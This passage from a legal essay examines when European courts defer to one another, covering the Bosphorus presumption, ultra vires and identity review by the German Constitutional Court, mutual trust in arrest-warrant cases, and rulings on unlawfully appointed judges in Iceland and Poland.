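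Six of the seventeen judges agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In their *Joint Concurring Opinion*, Rozakis, Tulkens and colleagues (2005) objected to reviewing a legal system in the abstract, because weighing a company's property against a public interest is by nature done case by case. They added that every Convention state could in a way claim an abstract review of this kind. They did not dispute that the Community had come to take rights seriously, but thought the majority had played down procedural gaps.

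The gap the six judges stressed most was that Bosphorus itself had no right to refer the question to the Luxembourg court; the Irish Supreme Court did that. They saw a preliminary reference, which is a request for interpretation and not an appeal, as an internal check made in advance, whereas an application to Strasbourg is an external check made afterwards by the person affected. They found it hard to accept that states could weaken the right to make such an application by transferring powers. They wrote that a Community standard would quietly replace the Convention's if the Strasbourg court could not verify equivalence case by case.

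This objection is much stronger when a national court never refers the question to Luxembourg than in the case that prompted it, where Bosphorus put its property arguments to the Luxembourg judges and they answered them. The six judges also found the threshold of manifest deficiency vague and too lenient towards the Community. They argued that the Convention sets a minimum, which another system may reach by different means but may not fall below.

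Georg Ress, the seventh judge with reservations, wrote separately that the presumption was unnecessary here and might even be dangerous. He thought the court could simply have held that a trading company must accept such losses for the sake of sanctions against a war. He also found the review of the Community rather formal, because the majority had examined Luxembourg's procedures but hardly looked at how strictly it protected property. He agreed to the presumption only on his own reading of manifest deficiency, under which protection is manifestly deficient if Luxembourg has no jurisdiction, restricts individuals' access too much, or plainly misapplies a Convention right, for instance by departing from settled Strasbourg case law. Only errors on new questions, on which Strasbourg had not yet ruled, would usually not count as manifest.

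### When the presumption applies at all

The state must show that the presumption covers its conduct before the applicant has anything to rebut. *ECHR Leading judgments on EU Law* (2024), a list prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, gives two conditions: Union law must have left the national authorities no discretion, and the Union's supervisory machinery must have been used to its full potential.

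The discretion condition follows from the reason for deferring, since a state that had a choice is responsible for what it chose. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where he had entered the Union. The Dublin II Regulation made Greece responsible for his claim but also allowed any other member state to examine it. Belgium could have kept him without breaking Union law, so the presumption did not apply. The court found that Belgium had violated the Convention by exposing him to detention and living conditions in Greece and to its defective asylum procedure. It took the same approach to Hungary in *Ilias and Ahmed* (2019), where directives let states choose whether to examine an asylum claim in full or to rely on another country.

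Whether the presumption applies depends largely on whether the state had a choice, and on what counts as one. *Recalibrating the strict obligations requirement of the Bosphorus doctrine of equivalent protection* describes how the Strasbourg court has used this condition to apply or set aside the presumption, while trying to preserve cooperation within the Union and still protect individuals. That makes the condition useful to judges but harder for anyone else to predict. For example, a court may treat a seemingly minor exception in a regulation as proof that the state was free to act otherwise.

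The machinery condition answers part of the six judges' objection. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), a Paris lawyer argued that rules based on European directives violated professional confidentiality by requiring lawyers to report clients they suspected of money laundering. France's highest administrative court had refused to make a preliminary reference to the EU's Court of Justice, which had never ruled on the question. The European Court of Human Rights therefore did not apply the presumption and examined the rules itself. An applicant gains only an ordinary examination when the presumption does not apply, and the lawyer still lost because the court found the duty to report compatible with his right to private life.

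When a national court of last instance refuses to refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the European Court of Human Rights requires it to justify the refusal under the exceptions that the Court of Justice recognises. In *Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014), the Strasbourg court found a violation because the Italian court had given no reasons. It does not give litigants a right to a reference or check whether the national court's reasons are correct under Union law. The German Constitutional Court's protection of the right to a lawful judge serves a similar purpose, since both courts defer to the Court of Justice but also make sure that questions reach it.

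The European Court of Human Rights would therefore probably apply the presumption to the beekeeper in the earlier example. The regulation left Germany no choice about publishing the addresses of her hives, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled on her privacy. If the German courts had refused to refer her case and the Court of Justice had never considered the point, the European Court of Human Rights would review the register without the presumption.

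### What a national court must examine

*Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016) concerned a Latvian whom a court in Cyprus had ordered to repay a debt. He had not appeared there and said he had never received a proper summons. The Latvian courts enforced the judgment under a Union regulation that lets judgments move between member states with few checks. The Strasbourg court found that the regulation left them no discretion. Nobody had asked for a preliminary reference, but the court held that the machinery condition could still be met without one. It asked whether the case had raised a serious question for the Luxembourg court and found that it had not.

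The court then told national judges that they should normally give full effect to the Union's rules on recognising each other's decisions. But if someone makes a serious and substantiated complaint that protection has been manifestly deficient, and Union law offers no remedy, judges may not refuse to examine the complaint merely because they are applying Union law. The court's registry says domestic courts may not apply such rules in an "automatic and mechanical" way.

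The first check falls to the national judge, who has the parties and the papers at hand, years before a case can reach Strasbourg. That judge need not reopen anything on a bare assertion, and a complaint that Union law can remedy belongs in the Union's own procedures. The Strasbourg court criticised the Latvian judges for not properly examining whether the debtor could still challenge the judgment in Cyprus. The debtor still lost, because Cypriot law had offered him a remedy and he had not used it after learning of the judgment.

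### Two men wanted in Romania

In *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights decided complaints by two men whom France had surrendered to Romania in 2016 under European arrest warrants. With such a warrant, the judicial authorities of one EU member state ask those of another to arrest and hand over a person, and the receiving court must normally agree. The European Court found that one surrender violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment and that the other did not.

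Codruț Moldovan had been sentenced to seven years and six months for human trafficking. HRWF's *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* reports that he cited rulings of both European courts to show that a Romanian prison would expose him to inhuman conditions. The Romanian authorities replied with assurances that his detention would comply with the Convention. The Court of Appeal in Riom found these assurances sufficient, and the Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, agreed.

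The European Court of Human Rights held that the presumption applied. The French judges had to assess the risk, but Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the court's case law, explains that this gave them no discretion in the relevant sense, because Union law strictly defined when they could refuse to execute a warrant. They had to establish a fact and then follow the consequence that Union law attached to it, whereas Belgium in *M.S.S.* had been free to keep an asylum seeker for any reason. The French judges also did not need to consult the EU's Court of Justice, which had recently ruled on warrants and prison conditions.

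Moldovan therefore had to prove a manifest deficiency, and he did so largely with information that the French judges already had. Romania had told them how much personal space he would have in prison. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, this figure alone should have created a strong presumption of a breach, and the Romanian assurances were stereotyped descriptions. The French judges could also have consulted the Strasbourg court's judgments on Romanian prisons. According to Lexploria's summary, they had a "sufficiently solid factual basis" for finding a real risk and could not simply defer to what Romania said. The Strasbourg court held that the presumption of equivalent protection was rebutted and ordered France to pay Moldovan €5,000.

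Gregorian Bivolaru had been sentenced in his absence to six years in prison for sexual offences against a minor. Sweden had granted him refugee status before Romania joined the Union, and he asked the French Court of Cassation to refer a question about the consequences of that status to the Court of Justice, but it refused. Because the question was serious and the Court of Justice had not answered it, the machinery condition was not met, and the European Court of Human Rights examined the refugee issue without any presumption in France's favour.

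He still lost, although the presumption did not apply to his main argument. The French courts had considered his refugee status, and Courthouse News reports that the charges against him were not political. His account of prison conditions was too general and poorly supported to establish a real risk to him. The other man won even though the presumption applied to his case. Specific official information about one prisoner's likely conditions mattered more than which test the court applied.

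Strasbourg Observers describe the judgment as the first to hold that executing a European arrest warrant violated the ban on inhuman treatment. It also appears to be the first in which anyone rebutted the *Bosphorus* presumption, almost sixteen years after the court created it. The registry's list of leading judgments contains no earlier example. The list alone does not show whether the long wait reflects good protection in the Union, a demanding threshold, or the court's habit of deciding difficult cases through the discretion condition.

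Union law already required the French courts to refuse a surrender that carried a real risk of inhuman treatment, and they had applied that safeguard badly, so the rebuttal was not a judgment against the Union's legal system. Callewaert, in *A matter of Cooperation, Trust, Complementarity, Autonomy and Responsibility*, even reads the case as evidence of how much Strasbourg trusts the Union's protection of rights. The next applicant will face the same presumption. An advantage of a case test is that a court can correct one failure without declaring that a whole system has failed.

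### Why the Court of Justice refused to defer in *Kadi*

The Court of Justice faced a similar question about the United Nations. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. States had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the Community did so by regulation. Kadi denied any connection with terrorism, but nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. In 2005 the Community's lower court held that it could review the regulation only against a few rules of international law that bind even the Security Council.

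On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that the Community's courts must in principle fully review whether every Community act respects fundamental rights, including acts that carry out Security Council resolutions. It stressed that it was reviewing the regulation, not the resolution behind it, a distinction much like the one the German court had drawn in 1974.

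The Commission had argued that the court should defer because people on the list could ask the UN committee to reconsider. The court found that this procedure was essentially diplomatic and did not offer judicial protection. The committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a removal, and it did not have to give the applicant reasons or evidence. The court found that the Community had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the Council could repair the defects.

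Twelve years earlier the same court had upheld the impounding of the Bosphorus aircraft under UN sanctions. The cases differ partly in what each party could contest. Bosphorus knew why Ireland had taken its aircraft, and two courts heard its arguments about ownership and control. Kadi could not answer the accusation against him because he did not know its basis. The UN system itself lacked equivalent protection, so there was no need to ask whether protection had been manifestly deficient in his particular case. The European Court of Human Rights takes these questions in the same order. Its registry notes that the presumption never arises where an organisation's protection is not equivalent, so it does not need to be rebutted.

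It is debatable whether *Kadi* is a case of conditional deference. The court's Advocate General, Miguel Poiares Maduro, had suggested that an independent tribunal at the United Nations might have released the Community from its duty to provide review. The court did not adopt this suggestion. It based its power of review on the Community's own constitution, which would support review even if the United Nations had an excellent court. In 2013, after the United Nations had appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its sanctions list, the court still insisted on full review and found that the UN procedure did not provide effective judicial protection.

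### The charge of a double standard

The six judges in *Bosphorus* warned that the presumption could divide the Convention's members into states that had joined organisations such as the Union and states that had not. Suppose Switzerland, which is outside the Union, adopts the beekeeper's public register by its own statute. In Strasbourg, a Swiss beekeeper would need only show that publishing her address is disproportionate, while a German beekeeper who suffers the same harm from the same register would have to show that the protection of her privacy was manifestly deficient.

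The court defends the presumption as necessary for cooperation between states. States have to keep their treaties, and an organisation like the Union cannot function if each member must recheck common rules before applying them. Ireland could not have released the aircraft without breaking a regulation it could not change alone. The presumption also applies only where another court has had the opportunity to examine the right in question, so the applicant has had judicial protection.

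Judge Ress of the European Court of Human Rights accepted part of this defence but objected that some parties to the Convention, such as Switzerland and Norway, do not belong to the Union, so one cannot say that all the parties agreed to give cooperation some priority over the Convention. In his view, the value of cooperation cannot entitle states to set up organisations that fall short of the Convention's standards.

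How much the double standard harms applicants depends on the right involved. The ban on inhuman treatment allows no balancing against public interests, and in both French cases the court looked for solid facts that showed a real risk, so the presumption seems to have made little difference there. In property and privacy cases, judges balance interests and can reach different answers without any of them being plainly wrong. The presumption then lets the Luxembourg court's answer stand even where the Strasbourg court might have preferred another. Ress expected supervision of Union members to be almost as intense as supervision of other states, and on prison conditions he has so far been right.

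### If the Union joins the Convention

Both sides of this debate assume that the Union itself remains outside the Convention. According to PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, the Treaty of Lisbon has obliged the Union to join since December 2009. Negotiators agreed on a draft accession agreement in 2013, but in December 2014 the Court of Justice held it incompatible with the Union's treaties. FRA, the Union's agency for fundamental rights, counts eleven issues the court wanted resolved. Negotiators produced a revised draft in March 2023, and on 21 November 2025 the Commission asked the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the treaties.

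The Court of Justice set a two-day hearing on EU accession to the Convention for 7 and 8 December 2026. In *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, Butler (2026) urges it to refuse again. In 2014 it would not let the European Court of Human Rights review foreign and security policy acts that the Court of Justice could not review itself, and the treaties have not changed since. *Between lights and shadows* is more hopeful, because the Court of Justice has since held that it may review such acts unless they are directly linked to the Union's political or strategic choices. Even after a favourable opinion, the Council must approve accession unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and every state in the Convention must accept the agreement.

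The Union's accession to the Convention would change the situation from which the presumption arose, because people could bring complaints against the Union directly. In a case against a member state, the Union could join as a second respondent, notably where the state could have avoided the violation only by disregarding Union law. Those are largely the cases the presumption now covers. If the Court found a violation, it would hold the Union and the state jointly responsible, so a state in Ireland's position would no longer answer alone for a rule it could not change.

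The draft also deals with the gap that *Michaud* exposed. If Luxembourg had not yet examined the Union rule in question, Strasbourg would have to give it time to do so before deciding. *EU Accession to the ECHR* estimates that this would take six to eight months under an accelerated procedure. The Union would decide whether the conditions for joining a case were met, and Strasbourg would have to accept its assessment.

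Accession would not automatically end the presumption, because the Strasbourg judges created it and only they can abandon it. They would have a strong argument for doing so. The Strasbourg court does not presume that Germany has complied with the Convention merely because the German Constitutional Court protects rights well, and a Union that had joined on similar terms would have little claim to better treatment. However, the draft accession agreement provides that accession shall not affect mutual trust between member states, while also requiring that Convention rights remain protected. The court could cite mutual trust to keep some deference, and an applicant could cite the protection of Convention rights to argue against it.

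## What has ended or limited deference between courts

European courts have refused to follow one another, or claimed the right to refuse, on four grounds: that the other body exceeded its powers, that its decision violates, in the case at hand, a principle that no majority can amend, that the legal system behind the decision is failing in a way that endangers the person concerned, or that the body is no longer a lawful court. Under its 1986 Solange II order, the German Constitutional Court would also stop deferring if the European Union's protection of rights declined generally, but it has never found such a decline.

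### An age limit and a margin of error

The Union has only the powers its member states have given it in the treaties. In ultra vires review, a national court checks whether a European body has acted outside those powers. The Bavarian beekeeper could use it only by arguing that the Union has no power to regulate hives in this way, and the harm the register does to her would hardly matter.

The German Constitutional Court set the terms of this review in a dispute over a temporary job. In February 2003, a car-parts supplier in the Honeywell group hired a man on a thirteen-month contract. To encourage employers to hire older unemployed people, a new German statute allowed fixed-term contracts without a special reason for employees aged 52 or over. The man sued to keep his job. While his case was in the labour courts, the Court of Justice held in another German case, *Mangold* (2005), that the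 statute discriminated by age and that national judges must not apply it.

*Mangold* was easy to criticise. Germany had until December 2006 to comply with the directive against age discrimination, and that deadline had not yet passed. The Court of Justice therefore also relied on an unwritten principle against age discrimination, which it derived partly from the constitutional traditions of the member states, although only two of the fifteen constitutions contained such a ban. The Federal Labour Court nevertheless followed the ruling, and the man won. Honeywell complained to the Constitutional Court that *Mangold* exceeded the Court of Justice's powers.

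The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010) set a high threshold. A European body must have manifestly exceeded its powers, and the excess must shift the division of powers in a structurally significant way, to the disadvantage of the member states. Unless existing case law already settles the point, the German court must first ask the Court of Justice about the disputed act. It must then allow the Court of Justice "a certain margin of error", and may not replace the answer with its own reading merely because accepted legal methods would allow a different one.

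On this basis the German judges did not need to decide whether *Mangold* was well reasoned. They held that even untenable reasoning would matter only if it in effect created a new power for the Union. Here the member states' governments, including Germany's, had already agreed to ban age discrimination when they adopted the directive. The Federal Constitutional Court added that Germany may have to compensate people who had relied on the statute, so an employer who lost under European law could still recover some money from Germany.

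Justice Herbert Landau dissented because he thought a clear excess of power should be enough, without the structural shift in powers that the majority also required. Powers can move in small steps, none of which is significant by itself. The majority cared more about keeping Union law uniform.

Other national courts have been more willing to reject Court of Justice rulings. In 2012 the Czech Constitutional Court declared that a Court of Justice ruling on pensions from the former Czechoslovakia was ultra vires. In *Ajos* (2016) the Danish Supreme Court refused to apply the same unwritten principle that Honeywell had attacked. The Court of Justice had told it to apply the principle in a dispute between an employer and a former employee, even against a Danish statute. The Danish judges found that Denmark's accession statute did not give the principle that effect.

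### Two trillion euros of government bonds

In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds on a large scale to raise inflation towards its target of just under two per cent. By late 2019 it and the national central banks held more than two trillion euros' worth under this Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). Several Germans, including the politicians Peter Gauweiler and Bernd Lucke, complained that the programme had become economic policy, which the treaties leave largely to the member states. As *Honeywell* required, the German Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice in 2017, which upheld the programme in *Weiss* in December 2018.

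On 5 May 2020 the German court rejected this answer by seven votes to one. The judges reasoned that monetary policy is hard to separate from economic policy because almost anything a central bank does affects the economy. They held that a proportionality test must mark the boundary by weighing the monetary aim against the economic side effects. The Court of Justice had asked whether the purchases could raise inflation and whether they went further than necessary. In the German judges' view, it had ignored the effects on savers, pension plans, house prices and governments' borrowing costs. They reasoned that a test that left out these effects could not mark any boundary, and would let the ECB decide the extent of its own powers.

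The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) state that the Court of Justice exceeds its mandate where its interpretation of the treaties is "not comprehensible". The German judges therefore treated that court's *Weiss* ruling as ultra vires and examined the ECB's purchase programme themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), faults the German government and parliament for failing to challenge the ECB, which had neither assessed nor substantiated that the programme was proportionate. The judges rejected the complainants' more serious charge, finding no violation of the ban on financing state budgets (European Sources Online, *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*).

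The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) required the German government and the Bundestag to take steps so that the ECB would carry out a proportionality assessment. It also declared that no German authority may take part in an ultra vires act. The Bundesbank, the German central bank and the largest participant in the purchases, therefore had to withdraw after a transitional period of three months unless the ECB showed in a new decision that the programme was proportionate.

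*PSPP mit „PEPP* (Brade 2020) calls the judgment the first in which the Constitutional Court openly refused to follow the Court of Justice, and disagrees with it. The judgment is hard to reconcile with *Honeywell*. The Court of Justice had given reasons, and courts often disagree about how closely judges should supervise a central bank. Critics also object that proportionality limits how a body uses its powers and cannot show that it lacked a power. The German judges' best reply is that the ECB is independent and answers to no parliament, so only a strict reading of its mandate connects it to the voters. This is a good argument for a stricter test than the one in *Weiss*, but a weaker argument that the *Weiss* test was incomprehensible, and the margin of error was meant to cover this sort of disagreement.

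### How the bond dispute ended

Three days after the judgment, the Court of Justice publicly repeated that it alone may declare that a Union institution has violated Union law. The president of the Commission said that the final word on Union law always comes from Luxembourg. The ECB could not take instructions from a national court without damaging its independence, but it could share its files. In June 2020 its Governing Council discussed the proportionality of its bond purchases and published an account of the meeting. It also allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July the Bundestag resolved that these satisfied the judgment, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds.

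Some of the complainants asked the Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment, arguing that the documents were inadequate. The court refused in April 2021 because the government and the Bundestag had dealt with the ECB's assessment and had wide discretion in judging whether it was adequate. The German court never stopped the programme, but its earlier refusal to defer did obtain an explanation.

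The Commission nevertheless opened an infringement procedure, which can end with the Court of Justice ruling against a member state and fining it. On 9 June 2021 it notified Germany that the judgment had violated the primacy of Union law. It closed the procedure on 2 December, after the German government formally recognised primacy and the authority of the Court of Justice. The government also accepted that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of Union acts, and promised to use all available means to prevent another ultra vires finding.

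A government cannot promise how independent judges will decide, and if it gained the power to keep such a promise fully, it would have destroyed the independence that makes the court worth deferring to. But the Commission had few better options. If it had sued Germany, the Court of Justice would have had to judge a dispute about its own authority, and Germany could have complied only by overruling its highest court. The settlement left both doctrines unchanged.

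### A church employer and the present German position

In December 2022 the Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the Union's borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, because it found that the Union had not manifestly exceeded its powers. The next large test was a job discrimination case. Siebold (2025) recounts in *Holy Orders or Higher Law* that Vera Egenberger, who was not a church member, applied in 2012 for a job at a Protestant organisation that required membership. She was rejected and sued for discrimination. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to check whether a church job really requires membership, and the Federal Labour Court then awarded her compensation. German constitutional law had long left that question largely to the churches, so the employer asked the Constitutional Court to disregard the Court of Justice's ruling as ultra vires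 and as an attack on Germany's constitutional identity.

The court issued its order on 29 September 2025 and published it on 23 October, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025), a note by the parliament's research staff. The employer won, though not on the ground it had hoped for. The Constitutional Court found that the Federal Labour Court had overlooked the discretion that EU law leaves to Germany, and so gave too little weight to the church's right to govern itself. The more a post matters to the community's religious identity, the more weight a demand for church membership now carries. The Constitutional Court overturned the Labour Court's judgment but left the EU Court of Justice's judgment in place.

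Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025), a commentary by Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger, explains that the German court asked whether the Court of Justice's interpretation was at least defensible and free of methodological arbitrariness, and found that it was. This brings the German court back to the restraint of *Honeywell*. Wendel and Geiger still find the test suspect, since a national court is judging how the Court of Justice reads its own law. They observe that the German judges relied entirely on academic writing in German to decide what was defensible, although lawyers discuss Union law in all its languages.

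The court then tested, without being asked, whether the Union's protection of religious self-determination still met the *Solange* standard, and concluded that it did. The banana order of 2000 had left unclear whether a complainant must show a decline across all rights. In *Egenberger*, the court settled the question by assessing whether protection of the specific right at issue is generally adequate. A complainant therefore has less to prove than before, though one bad ruling is still not enough.

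Verfassungsblog's *Religiously Sensitive Union Law in Fundamental-Rights Pluralism* (2026), by Hans Michael Heinig and Frank Schorkopf, suggests what evidence of a general failure might look like. Schorkopf represented the employer, so the article is partisan. It claims that religious freedom almost always gives way in Luxembourg when it conflicts with another interest protected by Union law, with one pair of cases as an exception. A long series of such defeats would be better evidence than any single one. But claims based on a right can also fail often because they are weak, and the Constitutional Court examined the Luxembourg case law itself and found the protection comparable.

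### A trial in Florence

In 1992 an appeal court in Florence sentenced an American in his absence to thirty years in prison for belonging to a criminal organisation and importing cocaine. German police arrested him in 2014 on a European arrest warrant. He said he had known nothing of the trial, and that under Italian law an appeal would not give him a new hearing of the evidence. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf still approved his surrender, satisfied that a new hearing was at least not impossible.

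The Constitutional Court set this decision aside on 15 December 2015. It held that criminal punishment requires personal guilt, a principle it derives from human dignity, which the Basic Law protects from amendment. A court can establish guilt only if it properly investigates the facts and the accused can defend himself. If Germany helps to enforce a sentence passed without these safeguards, German judges share responsibility for it. Because the man faced thirty years in prison, the Düsseldorf judges should have found out whether Italy would really examine the evidence again, instead of accepting that this was "not impossible".

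This was identity review. The man from the Florence case had to show only that his own dignity would be violated, and to explain in detail how, whereas the general test of 1986 required the mushroom importer to show a failure of European justice as a whole. Both tests remain in force, so the German court now defers on most rights until protection fails generally, but it does not defer on human dignity even in a single case.

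The court established this exception but did not use it, just as it had claimed a power in the maize case without using it. In 2015 it read the Union's rules on arrest warrants as already requiring a new trial with fresh evidence for someone who had known nothing of the proceedings. If so, the primacy of Union law did not require anything the Basic Law forbade, and the Düsseldorf judges had misapplied both Union law and the Basic Law. The court also considered the meaning of Union law so obvious that it did not consult the Court of Justice. That was a bold assumption, because the case concerned the limits of the Court of Justice's authority.

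The identity test is attractive because it protects individuals from inhuman results even when the system usually works. Its weakness is that "dignity" is broad enough for a determined complainant to describe many ordinary trial defects as attacks on it. The requirement of detailed proof is the main safeguard against identity review becoming a second appeal.

### Trust between states

The disputes so far concerned deference to the Union. *Reverse Solange*, by Armin von Bogdandy and five co-authors (2012), proposed that the Union conditionally defer to its member states. It was written while a new Hungarian government was bringing the media and other institutions under its control, largely in areas where the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not bind the states. Under the proposal, the Union would presume that each member state respects the essence of fundamental rights, and would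 not intervene as long as that presumption held. Systemic failure would rebut the presumption, but isolated violations would not. Once it was rebutted, people could invoke their rights as Union citizens before their own courts, which could ask the Court of Justice for help.

The threshold protects states from having a European court second-guess every national judgment. The proposal also gives honest national judges an ally when their government turns against them, but it works only if some honest judges remain, because a captured court will not refer the question. In 2018, in a case about the pay of Portuguese judges, the Court of Justice held that member states must keep their courts independent. It based this duty on a treaty article that requires every member state to provide effective legal protection, and did not adopt the argument from citizenship.

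The Court of Justice requires mutual trust between member states. Each must normally presume that the others respect fundamental rights, and may not check whether another state has done so in a particular case. *Aranyosi and Căldăraru* (April 2016) set out an exception. Hungary wanted Pál Aranyosi for two burglaries, and Romania wanted Robert Căldăraru to serve a sentence for driving without a licence. The Higher Regional Court in Bremen had to decide whether to surrender them, and it knew that the Strasbourg court had condemned overcrowded prisons in both countries.

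The Court of Justice prescribed a two-step test. The judge first looks for objective, reliable, specific and up-to-date evidence of deficiencies in the other state's prisons. Judgments of international courts and reports by the Council of Europe can supply such evidence. The deficiencies may be general or may affect only certain groups or places. Deficiencies alone do not justify a refusal. The judge must next determine whether this particular person faces a real risk of inhuman treatment, and must ask the other state where and how it will hold him. The judge must postpone the surrender while that risk remains, and may end the procedure if the other state cannot dispel it within a reasonable time.

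This sequence spares the judge from investigating every prison in Europe and lets the other state answer before anyone refuses its request. It also makes good use of evidence, because prison conditions can be measured. An official can say which prison will hold a person and how many square metres he will have. The Romanian figure that helped Moldovan win in Strasbourg came from such an inquiry.

### Whether a Polish court would be independent

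In *LM* (July 2018), the Court of Justice applied the two steps to courts. Poland wanted Artur Celmer, who was living in Ireland, on charges of drug trafficking. He argued that recent laws had put the Polish judiciary under political control and that he would not get a fair trial. Justice Aileen Donnelly of the Irish High Court thought the damage to the Polish system was so deep that testing his individual risk made little sense. She asked the Court of Justice whether she still had to apply that test.

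The Court of Justice held that the Irish judge must first establish whether systemic or general deficiencies threaten the independence of the Polish courts, and may rely on the Commission's formal assessment of Poland. The judge must then also ask whether those deficiencies would affect the courts that would try the man, given his personal situation, the charge and the circumstances. Judges may suspend all surrenders to a state only after the European Council, made up of heads of state and government, has found that the state seriously and persistently violates the Union's values. Every member except the one from the state concerned must agree to such a finding, and the European Council has never made one.

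Donnelly found that the systemic deficiencies were proved but saw no specific reason to think Celmer's own trial would be unfair, and ordered his surrender. The Irish Supreme Court agreed in 2019. In 2020, Dutch judges suggested that the decline had gone far enough for courts to skip the individual step. The Court of Justice rejected this, reasoning that defects in a system do not affect every decision of every court in it, and that refusing all surrenders would let suspects escape trial.

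The test works much less well for judicial independence than for prisons. A government that controls judges' promotions and discipline need not interfere in an ordinary drugs case to influence it, and nobody can predict which judge will hesitate to rule against the government. Some of the evidence must also come from the authorities whose independence is in doubt. The argument that refusing surrender lets suspects escape trial is still strong, because refusal hurts victims who had no part in the capture of the courts. The individual step may require the wrong evidence. An accused burglar usually cannot meet it, though an accused opponent of the government can. That may be roughly the right result as far as risk is concerned, but the burglar is still tried by judges whom the government can punish.

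### Judges without a lawful appointment

In 2017 Iceland created a Court of Appeal with fifteen judges. An expert committee assessed 33 candidates and recommended fifteen. The justice minister replaced four of them with lower-ranked candidates without giving adequate reasons. Parliament then approved the whole list in a single vote, although the law required a separate vote on each name. One of the four replacements later sat on the panel that upheld a 17-month prison sentence for Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson, a driver who had admitted the offences. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the panel that heard his appeal was not a lawful court.

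He did not claim that the judge was biased or the sentence wrong. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (1 December 2020) that he did not have to. It asked three questions:

1. Did the appointment manifestly violate domestic law? Strasbourg normally follows the national courts on this, unless their reading is arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable.
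2. Did the violation concern a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, one that protects the courts against undue influence? A purely technical slip does not count.
3. Did the national courts effectively examine the violation and remedy its consequences?

Iceland failed on all three. Its Supreme Court had held that the minister broke the law, but later let Ástráðsson's conviction stand without considering what the violation meant for his right to a lawful court. The Strasbourg court found that Iceland had violated the Convention, but did not require it to reopen every case the four judges had decided. It also observed that the case for leaving an appointment alone grows stronger with time, because people need to rely on judgments.

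*Xero Flor v. Poland* (7 May 2021) applied the same questions to a constitutional court. Deer and wild boar had ruined part of a company's turf farm, and the company believed the compensation rules were unconstitutional. A panel of five judges at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ended its case in 2017. One of the five had been elected to a seat that was already filled. The outgoing parliament had elected judges to vacant seats in October 2015, but in December the new majority elected others to the same seats, and the president swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that December, while its lawful judges were still in control, that the second election was unconstitutional. The Strasbourg court relied on the Tribunal's rulings and found that the panel was not a tribunal established by law. It did not decide whether the company was owed more compensation.

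The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025), delivered on 18 December. It held that the Constitutional Tribunal as such does not meet the requirements of an independent and impartial tribunal, citing the election of the three judges in December 2015 and the choice of the Tribunal's president a year later. The meeting to nominate her was held the day it was called, with one of the fifteen judges absent. Eight of the fourteen present refused to vote, so the candidates lacked the majority that the Polish constitution requires.

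The Commission had brought the case because of two judgments from 2021, one of them K 3/21, in which the Tribunal had declared parts of the Union treaties unconstitutional. The Court of Justice condemned these judgments as well, and its reasoning applies beyond Poland. It held that national courts may not decide for themselves how far the Union's powers extend and may raise doubts only through a preliminary reference. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, concludes that neither constitutional identity nor ultra vires review can override the primacy of Union law. Less than three months before the judgment, the German Constitutional Court had carried out an ultra vires review in *Egenberger*. The Court of Justice thus denies this power to independent courts like the German one as well as to the captured Polish Tribunal, and who has the final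 say remains disputed.

If a court is unlawful, judges in other courts must decide what to do with its rulings. *‘R’ S.A. v AW ‘T’ sp. z o.o* (2025), an Advocate General's opinion at the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how Poland's Supreme Court set aside a judgment of the Court of Appeal in Kraków and sent the case back. The appeal judges doubted that the Supreme Court chamber that had done this was a lawful court, but Polish law forbade them to say so. In the same case, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2025) of 4 September held that a lower court must be able to check whether a higher one is an independent tribunal established by law. An earlier Polish case, *W.Ż.* (2021), had held that judges must treat an order from an unlawfully appointed judge as void if Union law cannot otherwise take effect.

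That remedy creates a problem because people have divorced, paid debts and gone to prison under such rulings. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski told Courthouse News that the December judgment weakens the authority of the Tribunal's past decisions. Whether each decision can stand will depend on the ruling itself and on how long people have relied on it.

### Judging the ruling and judging the court

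The hospital in the earlier example can reject a blood count because it is absurd, or because the laboratory has lost its accreditation. Ultra vires review and identity review resemble the first case, because the reviewing court assumes that a genuine court made the decision and examines its content or its effect on one person. The reviewing court has to understand the law in question well enough to tell a grave error from a mere disagreement, and the PSPP judgment shows how hard this is even for very good judges. Under the tests in *Ástráðsson* and *Xero Flor*, a court examines the institution that made the ruling. The evidence is mostly dates, votes and appointment rules, and a litigant can win even if the ruling was right. But these tests do not help against a bad ruling from a properly appointed court. Under *Aranyosi* and *LM*, a court examines the system first and then predicts how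 it will treat one person, before there is any ruling to read.

| Ground | Threshold | Proof | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
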